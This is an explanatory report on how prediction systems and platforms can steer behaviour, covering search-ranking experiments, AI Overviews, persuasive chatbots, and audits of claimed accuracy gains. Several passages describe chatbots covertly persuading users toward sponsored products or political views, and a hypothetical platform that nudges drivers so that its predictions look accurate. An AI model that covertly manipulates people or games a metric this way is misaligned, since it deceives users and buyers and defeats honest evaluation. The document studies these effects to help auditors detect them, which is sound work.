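| Advertisements and shopping box added | First | 44% |
| Down one place, shopping box added | First | 53% |
| Down one place, advertisements and shopping box added | First | 66% |

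The paper's summary gives the loss from moving down one place as 42%, but its results section gives 44%, which matches the fall from 43% to 24%. The last four rows cover only searches where Google would normally show a shopping box. These made up 3.2% of the total, or roughly 1,500 clicks split across seven versions of the page, so the 66% figure is much less certain than the 44%.

To get a lower bound on P from these findings, the analyst can record whether each user clicks the result that Google ranks first. Moving that result down one place changed the probability of a click by 0.19, and moving it down two places changed the probability by 0.27. P was therefore at least 0.27 among these participants.

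Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that every ranking they tested was close to performatively stable, at least among rankings that don't vary by user. If a search engine checked its ranking by asking whether the top result got the most clicks, even a deliberately altered ranking would pass.

Google's own ranking was still informative, since its top result attracted more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved either one there. Comparing different results in the same position, as here, gives evidence of learning. Evidence of steering comes from comparing the same result in different positions.

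### How far the Powermeter figures apply

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited people they trusted, in person or by email, so the participants may not represent search users in general. The researchers expect the broad pattern to hold more widely but leave the exact size of the effect open. They note that the European Commission had reported a similar effect for British users when a result moved down two places. The Bing figures suggest an even larger position effect, but they come from only about 600 searches and are very uncertain.

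The extension sent data only when someone clicked, so searches that ended without a click are missing. If moving the best result down made some people give up, the experiment would not show it. The 0.27 is a change per recorded click, and the change per search would be smaller if many searches end without a click.

The design assumes that an altered page affects only the search in which it appears. Large changes would make this implausible, because users who kept getting poor results might start to distrust the first result or switch to another search engine. An experiment on Bing in the Commission's investigation had to stop after one week because users reacted to the drop in quality. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore kept their changes small, and early testers gave no sign of noticing them.

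This caution makes the short-term estimate more reliable but leaves the long-term effect unknown. If Google permanently put worse results first, some users might leave, and others would probably learn to scroll further, which would weaken the effect on clicks.

### The Google Shopping case

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results, often by several places, and displayed its own in a prominent box. The EU's General Court dismissed Google's challenge, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024.

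Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed their swaps and hidden boxes as mild versions of this conduct. They then worked through a hypothetical example of what it could do to a rival's traffic. Suppose 80% of the rival's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the rival is among the top two results. In first place the rival could lose 66% of its clicks. If the loss is a fifth smaller in second place, a cautious average is 0.8 × 0.66, or about 53%. Google could then redirect this share of the rival's traffic:

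0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53 ≈ 30%

The 66% figure includes the effect of ordinary advertisements, but the case concerned Google's shopping box. Using the 53% figure, which covers only the box and the swap, lowers the result to about 24%. Both results measure power over one website's traffic. Google's power over everything its users click would be far smaller, because few searches involve price comparison.

The Digital Markets Act bars large platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than rivals'. In July 2026, the Commission found that Google Search still favoured Alphabet's services, including those for comparing prices and booking flights, trains and accommodation (European Commission, 2026, *Case DMA.100193*). Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, puts the fine for search at €460 million and notes that the finding does not cover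 Google's AI-written answers. A penalty for restrictions in Google's app store brought the total to €890 million, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*.

An experiment like Powermeter could help check whether Google's response to such a decision works. Researchers could measure how many clicks rivals gain under the new design without knowing how Google's algorithm produces it.

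### AI answers above the search results

Google now often places an AI Overview, a written summary with links to its sources, above the ordinary results. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) tested the effect of these overviews with another Chrome extension. The study recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and observed each for up to two weeks. One group used Google as normal. For a second group, the extension removed the overviews and moved the other results up.

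Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, in about 42% of searches. In those searches, people made an average of 0.38 clicks per search on ordinary results when they saw the overview and 0.61 when they did not, so the overview reduced clicks by 38%. People clicked no ordinary results in 72% of these searches with the overview and 54% without it. In searches that would not have triggered an overview, the two groups clicked at similar rates, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), a July 2026 summary, gives a revised reduction of 39.8%.

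Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where removing the overview raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Removing one from lower down made no difference. Google chose these positions, so searches with an overview at the top may also differ in other ways from those with one lower down. Over 95% of participants either noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure.

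Averaged over all searches, the overviews reduced clicks to other websites by about 0.42 × 0.23 = 0.10 per search, or roughly 15%. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compares English Wikipedia articles with versions in other languages that the launch of overviews presumably did not affect, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives the estimated loss of traffic as also about 15%. The close match is partly luck, since Wikipedia attracts different searches from the web as a whole.

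Simply comparing pages with and without AI summaries could have given a wrong estimate of the summaries' effect, as a simple comparison did for advertisements. The Pew Research Center found that users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Those pages answered different questions, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. But the trial by Agarwal and Sen showed that a similar comparison within its normal group (0.38 clicks with an overview, 0.63 without) would have been nearly right, which nobody could have known from the comparison alone.

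A third group in the trial had all its searches sent to Google's conversational AI Mode. Many of these participants removed the extension or installed another one to get around it. Clicks appeared to fall even more in the searches that remained, but Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because the people who stayed may differ from those who left.

### Chatbots that sell and persuade

A chatbot can reorder its suggestions, but it can also argue for one of them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so without promotion people would choose a sponsored title about 20% of the time.

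| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked them higher in an ordinary search | 22.4% | 2.4 |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 6.8 |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 41.2 |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.5 |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 20.7 |

An auditor who tested only the order of the list would estimate the chatbot's power at about 0.07, although the same chatbot could change at least 41% of choices by arguing. The stakes were low, however. Only about a third of participants kept their book when offered $1 instead. People choosing a mortgage might be harder to influence.

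Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Two other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups ended the study with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

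The researchers expressed the results as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while one open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was statistically significant but only about a tenth of the open effect.

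The chatbot argued for the payment with some people and against it with others. Velez and colleagues counted each movement towards the chatbot's side as positive, so the two directions did not cancel out.

The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to argue. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Even after adjusting for exposure, the covert effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The covert arguments were short asides in conversations about something else. The survey timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants gave their views immediately after it, whereas some covert arguments were weeks old when participants were surveyed.

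The company's power is at least 0.21 if it can get its users to have the open conversation, and at least 0.01 if it can't. The researchers could arrange one for everybody in the group, but a company can't make its customers discuss basic income. If 5% of customers were willing to and nobody else changed their views, the effect on the whole population would be 0.05 × 21, or about 1 point.

A company could also make the covert version stronger, but more users might notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a separate study reported by LSE found that chatbots with extra training in persuasion were up to 51% more convincing than those without it. Models also differ in persuasiveness. In experiments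 with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. An auditor should therefore state which models, training and instructions the action set includes.

### From an effect on clicks to a steering gain

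Like the Amazon study, these experiments measured people's behavior, not a loss. To calculate a steering gain, an analyst also needs the firm's loss function and its prediction for each person.

Take the top Google result, which received 24% of clicks in second place and 43% in first. If Google predicted a click with probability q and second place is the reference, the squared-error formula from the Wisconsin example gives:

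steering gain = 0.19 × (2q − 1)

If q was 0.43, exactly right for first place, the steering gain is −0.027. If q was 0.8, the gain is 0.114.

The analyst also needs to know how the effect varies with the prediction, because the average effect and average prediction don't determine the steering gain. Suppose Google predicts 66% for half of searches and 20% for the other half, and both predictions are right when the result is in first place. If moving up from second place adds 19 points in each half, the average steering gain is −0.027. If it adds 30 points in the first half and 8 in the second, the average effect is still 19 points, but the average steering gain is +0.024.

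The loss function matters just as much. Suppose Google treats its ranking as a prediction that the user will click the top result, and counts every other click as an error. Its error rate is then 57% when it displays its own ranking. The same prediction is wrong 76% of the time for users who see the first two results swapped. The steering gain is 19 percentage points, whereas squared error with q = 0.43 gave a small negative gain from the same clicks.

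To calculate the learning gain, the analyst needs a second model. Suppose an older ranking had the first two results in the opposite order, and its top result received 35% of clicks, for an error rate of 65%. On those same users, Google's new ranking has an error rate of 76%, so its learning gain is −11 points. Yet the new ranking is better, because its top result would get 43% of clicks in first place, compared with 35% for the older ranking's choice. The old records make the old ranking look better because users tended to click whatever it put first.

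A fairer reference would show the two results in random order. Suppose the older ranking's choice gets 15% of clicks in second place. In random order it would average 25%, and the new ranking's choice would average 33.5%. The new ranking has a learning gain of 8.5 points over the old one, and showing its choice first adds a steering gain of 9.5 points.

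## Checking a claimed accuracy gain

A buyer considering a more accurate model will usually ask for a test on new data. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, invented a case in which such a test misleads the buyer. A ride-sharing platform wants to sell an insurer risk scores for drivers, and the two agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the app while driving. The sale has four steps:

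1. The platform takes a model that it trained earlier on its own records.
2. It picks a sample of drivers and predicts each one's app use seven days ahead. It can give these predictions to the insurer immediately.
3. During the week, it varies the number and type of notifications so that each driver's app use moves towards the prediction.
4. At the end of the week, the insurer compares the predictions with what the drivers did, finds small errors and buys the scores.

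An insurer that receives the predictions early knows the platform can't alter them afterwards, but the platform can still change how people drive. In this case, it sends notifications to drivers with high predicted risk, which keeps them on their phones and makes them more dangerous.

Shmueli and Tafti do not claim that any platform has done this, but they point out that it could happen without intent to deceive. For example, a team might use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and reward the software for small prediction errors.

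### How pushing people lowers the error

For drivers with the same features, the expected squared error normally has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is how much these drivers differ from one another for reasons the model can't see. Bias is their average behaviour minus the model's average prediction. Variance is how much the prediction would change if the platform trained the model on a different sample. Shmueli and Tafti show that when the platform also pushes the drivers, the formula becomes:

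expected error = new noise + (push + bias)² + variance

The push is the average change in behaviour that the notifications cause. Suppose certain drivers would use the app for 6 minutes an hour, but the model predicts 9 on average. The bias is then 6 − 9 = −3.

| | Noise | Push and bias | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notifications | 4 | (0 − 3)² = 9 | 1 | 14 |
| Notifications add 3 minutes | 4 | (3 − 3)² = 0 | 1 | 5 |
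| They also make drivers more alike | 1 | (3 − 3)² = 0 | 1 | 2 |

The error falls from 14 to 2 with the same model, so the entire drop is a steering gain. The drivers now use their phones 50% more.

A push reduces the middle term if it is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the bias. Adding 6 minutes would take the drivers from 6 to 12, as far above the prediction as they were below it, so the middle term would stay the same. The platform can reduce noise by tailoring notifications to each driver, but clumsy notifications could increase it.

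In the formula, pushing leaves the variance unchanged, on the assumption that the push would be the same whichever training sample the platform had used. But a platform that pushes outcomes toward the prediction it actually made can cancel the variance too. If every driver ended up exactly at the predicted figure, the error would be zero however unstable the model was.

Steering can therefore hide a poor model. If the insurer buys the predictions and the notifications stop, its error will be 14 instead of 2. Shmueli and Tafti think a customer probably can't work out the 14 from the 2 and should ask for the error the platform estimated when it first tested the model. The worse the model, the further the platform has to push people, so a platform with little performative power can hide only small flaws.

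The customer's own A/B tests probably won't reveal the pushing either. If the insurer sends one safety message to a random half of its drivers and a different one to the rest, each half will contain about the same share of drivers whom the platform has pushed, so the effect of the pushing cancels out. Detecting it requires randomising the pushing, as in the two-arm trial.

An insurer that can't arrange such a trial can at least make the deception harder by asking for scores for every driver and secretly choosing which ones to check. The platform would then have to push every driver toward the predicted outcome. If it kept doing so after the sale, the scores would stay accurate, but the insurer would be paying for a service that makes some of its drivers more dangerous.

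### Why a model can pass every test on live data

Suppose an auditor examines the invented video platform after many rounds of retraining. The model predicts a 0.9 probability of watching for one type of user and 0.1 for the other, and 90% of the first type and 10% of the second watch. The predictions are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the model predicts. The live loss has fallen from 0.25 to 0.09, and next month's data will give the same result.

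Without any influence from predictions, 70% and 30% would watch. A rival model that predicts 0.7 and 0.3 correctly describes users' own tastes, but its loss on current users is 0.13, so the auditor would reject it. Predicting 0.5 for everyone has a loss of 0.25 on either population. Compared with that benchmark, the retrained model reduces the loss by 64% on current users and doesn't reduce it on the original ones.

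Perdomo shows that this is a general problem. If forecasts of yes-or-no events pass a broad enough set of calibration tests, they are performatively stable, so no model in a matching set of rivals does better on the data the forecasts produce. The outcomes look like draws from the forecaster's own probabilities, so an observer might conclude that the forecasts have no influence.

Such forecasts may also be useless, like those in Perdomo's example that stay close to one half and explain none of the variation in outcomes. A buyer should therefore ask both whether a model is calibrated and how much better it predicts than a forecast that always gives the average.

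A more revealing check is calibration on people the model has not influenced. The retrained video model would fail it, because it predicts 90% for users who originally watched 70% of the time. Drift can cause the same failure, so the ideal comparison group is chosen at random from the same period.

### Signs that call for a closer look

An auditor without such a group can look for indirect signs of steering. Each of them can also have an innocent explanation.

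| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes cluster closely around individual predictions | The model is good, or something else drives both, as an asking price does for house prices | Whether people's behaviour follows when an update changes their predictions |
| People with the same prediction become more alike | Erratic users have left, or conditions have become calmer | Everyone present at launch, and a similar group without the model |
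| Accuracy vanishes where people don't see the predictions | Those people differ, or their records are worse | Randomly chosen groups with and without predictions |
| Predictions are more extreme than outcomes, but the loss keeps falling | The model is overfitted, and outcomes have become easier to predict for other reasons | Whether outcomes became more extreme only where the model was in use |
| Accuracy drops soon after a sale | The buyer's customers differ from the test sample | Whether notifications or page designs changed at the time of the sale |

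A model's accuracy often changes for reasons unrelated to its own influence on outcomes. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out that patients, treatments and methods of recording data all change over time, so a medical model's accuracy can drift.

*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) explains why steering can make outcomes more extreme. In the paper, a forecaster publishes one probability for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a drug will help a patient. As in the biased-coin example, the forecaster can gain by publishing a less accurate forecast that makes the outcome more certain.

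Suppose the drug would help 60% of patients, and a placebo effect moves this share part of the way towards the published forecast. A forecast of 60% would always come true, with a loss of 0.24. The table shows the forecasts with the lowest live loss according to their formula:

| How far the share moves towards the forecast | Best forecast | Share helped | Live loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
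| 20% of the way | 63% | 61% | 0.239 |
| 40% of the way | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| Half the way | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

In the third row, the forecaster exaggerates by 12 percentage points and moves the average by 8 to reduce the loss by about 3%. A small steering gain can therefore accompany a large change in what happens to people. Here the change is welcome because more patients get better, but if the drug would have helped only 40% without any forecast, the same incentive would push that share down to 32%.

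Tsoy and colleagues find that minimising live loss can push averages towards extremes in two cases. In the first, people move towards the forecast, as in the table. In the second, people move strongly away from the forecast, and the forecaster updates too quickly for them to adapt before each forecast is scored. Publishing a poor forecast now can then benefit the forecaster, because people's reaction will make the next outcome more certain.

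If people move away from the forecast but have time to adapt, the average moves towards one half instead. In the one-round version of the model, a forecaster who ignores this reaction moves the average further than one who minimises live loss. Extreme averages can therefore indicate some kinds of steering, but steering can also occur without them.

### When an earlier model has shaped the baseline

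Even a test on records from before the launch can mislead if people were already responding to an older model. SPARRA, the Scottish score for the risk of emergency hospital admission, is an example. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes its fourth version, which was developed with records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. Throughout those years, general practitioners could see the third version's scores and act on them.

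The new version looked better on these records, with an AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.78 for the old one. Among the 50,000 people each version rated most at risk, the new version's group had about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die. But if doctors prevented some admissions among people the old version had flagged, each of those counted as an error by the old version. Nobody can tell how much of the new version's advantage came from this. Liley and colleagues write that they can't assess how the health system would behave without the score, because doctors throughout Scotland have access to it.

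Simply replacing the old version could also be dangerous, for the same reason as updating the influenza risk assessment. Suppose patients with a condition have a 40% risk of admission. The old version predicts 40%, doctors arrange extra care, and the risk falls to 25%. The new version is trained on these patients' records and predicts 25%.

| | Prediction | Actual risk | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
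| Old version in use | 40% | 25% | 0.210 |
| New version, tested on the same records | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| New version in use, with no extra care | 25% | 40% | 0.263 |

Based on the test, the error should fall. But once doctors see the 25% prediction and stop arranging extra care, the error rises and more patients end up in hospital. In this example, the learning gain is about 0.02 and the steering gain is −0.075.

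Liley and colleagues propose giving doctors the higher of the two scores. In the example, doctors would still see 40% and provide the extra care. Across the population, this slightly reduces the AUC and makes the scores less well calibrated, but it avoids telling doctors that a patient is safe because earlier patients received help.

An auditor should therefore ask which models were in use when the firm collected its baseline data. If the firm compared its new model with last year's model on last year's data, ten earlier models may already have shaped the population in that data.

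### When the mix of outcomes changes

Steering can also change how common an outcome is, which affects many measures of accuracy. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) studies medical alerts that prompt staff to prevent the predicted event. In an invented example, a model raises an alert for 200 of 1,000 patients. If staff did nothing, 100 of those 200 would deteriorate, along with 40 of the other 800. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 60 cases.

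| | If staff did nothing | After staff prevent 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that come true | 50% | 20% |
| Cases that the model catches | 71% | 50% |
| Patients without an alert who stay well | 95% | 95% |
| Model's error rate | 14% | 20% |
| Error rate of predicting that everyone will stay well | 14% | 8% |

Most of the model's figures get worse because its alerts helped patients. Among patients without an alert, the share who stay well doesn't change, because the model affects care only through its alerts. If doctors could also see the risk scores, that share might change too.

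The last row shows how steering can make a useless model look better. If a firm makes an event rarer, a model that always predicts "no" becomes more accurate, even though it can't identify who is at risk. In that case, a fall in the error rate from 14% to 8% would not reflect better forecasting. A report should give the error rate of this always-"no" benchmark before and after the launch.

Ansari and colleagues also offer a way to correct for prevention. For the share of alerts that would have come true, the formula is:

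corrected share = observed share − (model's effect on the event rate / share of patients with an alert)

In the example, the model lowered the event rate from 14% to 8%, an effect of −0.06, and 20% of patients had an alert. The corrected share is 0.20 + 0.06/0.20 = 0.50, which is right.

A hospital can't observe the model's effect directly, so Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the share of patients treated before and after launch and the treatment's effect on them. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. When the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected share of alerts that came true was about 65% too low. The method requires records of everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and nobody can fully test whether anything is missing.

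### Accuracy and welfare need separate verdicts

A model can also become more accurate by harming people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* uses the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital predicts survival with a model based on how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook but benefit more from radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the people it would have helped.

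Suppose the two groups are equally large. When everyone received treatment, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived for six months. Under the new policy, survival stays at 70% in the slow-growing group but falls to 20% in the fast-growing group. Overall survival drops from 55% to 45%, but the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

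Whether a rise in AUC is good news depends on what the model predicts and whom the hospital treated before:

| The model predicts | Policy before the model | Policy with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Treat everyone | Treat those likely to survive | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival | Treat no one | Treat those likely to survive | Benefit | Harm |
| A heart attack | Treat everyone | Treat those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
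| A heart attack | Treat no one | Treat those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

In each row, only one group's treatment changes, so the change in AUC shows whether that group did better or worse. The table applies only if the model divides patients into two groups and the groups' proportions stay the same. The paper recommends the table for investigating models that hospitals adopted without a proper trial, not for approving new ones.

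The last row includes the successful warning, which lowers the model's AUC by preventing heart attacks. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians usually follow them and the model then seems to overestimate risk, the model may be working well. But a model that simply exaggerates risk would look the same, so the hospital still needs to compare patients' outcomes.

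Regulators could make the same mistake as a hospital that monitors only the AUC. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* reports that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency on monitoring medical AI focused on predictive performance. The paper recommends comparing patients' outcomes in trials that randomise caregivers.

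### Whether steering is objectionable in itself

Shmueli and Tafti worry about users' well-being and their control over their own lives. Platforms usually influence people without their knowledge or consent, often for commercial reasons. Psychologists developed behaviour modification to improve some part of a person's life, but the platform in the driving example uses it to improve a sales demonstration. Making people more predictable may also make them more alike.

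Perdomo defends steering in general as "a feature, not a bug". Doctors predict disease to prevent it, and governments predict poverty to reduce it. A forecaster who only tries to match outcomes may settle for a bad situation that a different forecast would have improved.

It may also be impossible to avoid influencing the outcome without publishing an inaccurate forecast. Suppose a road has a 60% chance of being clear if nobody publishes a forecast, and more drivers take it when the forecast is good. For one strength of this reaction, the model that Tsoy and colleagues use implies that a forecast of 54% is accurate, but only because publishing it lowers the chance from 60% to 54%. Only a forecast of 40% would leave the chance at 60%, and that forecast would be 20 percentage points too low.

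These arguments justify influence that serves a purpose people have reason to want, but not steering people just to reduce a model's error. A platform that steers drivers to match its predictions makes them use their phones more if the model overestimated their use and less if it underestimated it. Some drivers become safer, but only because the model underestimated their phone use. A school that helps pupils graduate can defend its influence by pointing to graduation rates, whether or not its predictions come true.

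An auditor can report a steering gain without deciding whether the steering is harmful. Even harmless steering isn't evidence that a model understands people better, so a seller who presents it that way is misleading the buyer.

### What a credible report must state

Buyers may have to ask for much of this information. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, doesn't require authors to explain how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect performance. A credible report on an accuracy gain should state:

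- **The measure:** the outcome, population, loss and time period, and whether the firm chose them before seeing the results.
- **The reference:** the old model, and any earlier models that had already influenced the people in the baseline data.
- **The four losses:** each model's loss on each population, with its uncertainty, so that readers can split the gain in either order.
- **The evidence:** which losses come from a randomised trial, which rely on assumptions and which are unknown.
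- **The influence:** what people saw, what staff did in response, and whether any system had the goal of reducing prediction error.
- **The test sample:** who chose it, and whether the firm knew which people the buyer would check.
- **The benchmark:** the loss from predicting the average for everyone, before and after the launch.
- **The missing people:** who left or has no recorded outcome, and how the analysis treats them.
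- **The effect on people:** how outcomes changed for each group, reported separately from accuracy.
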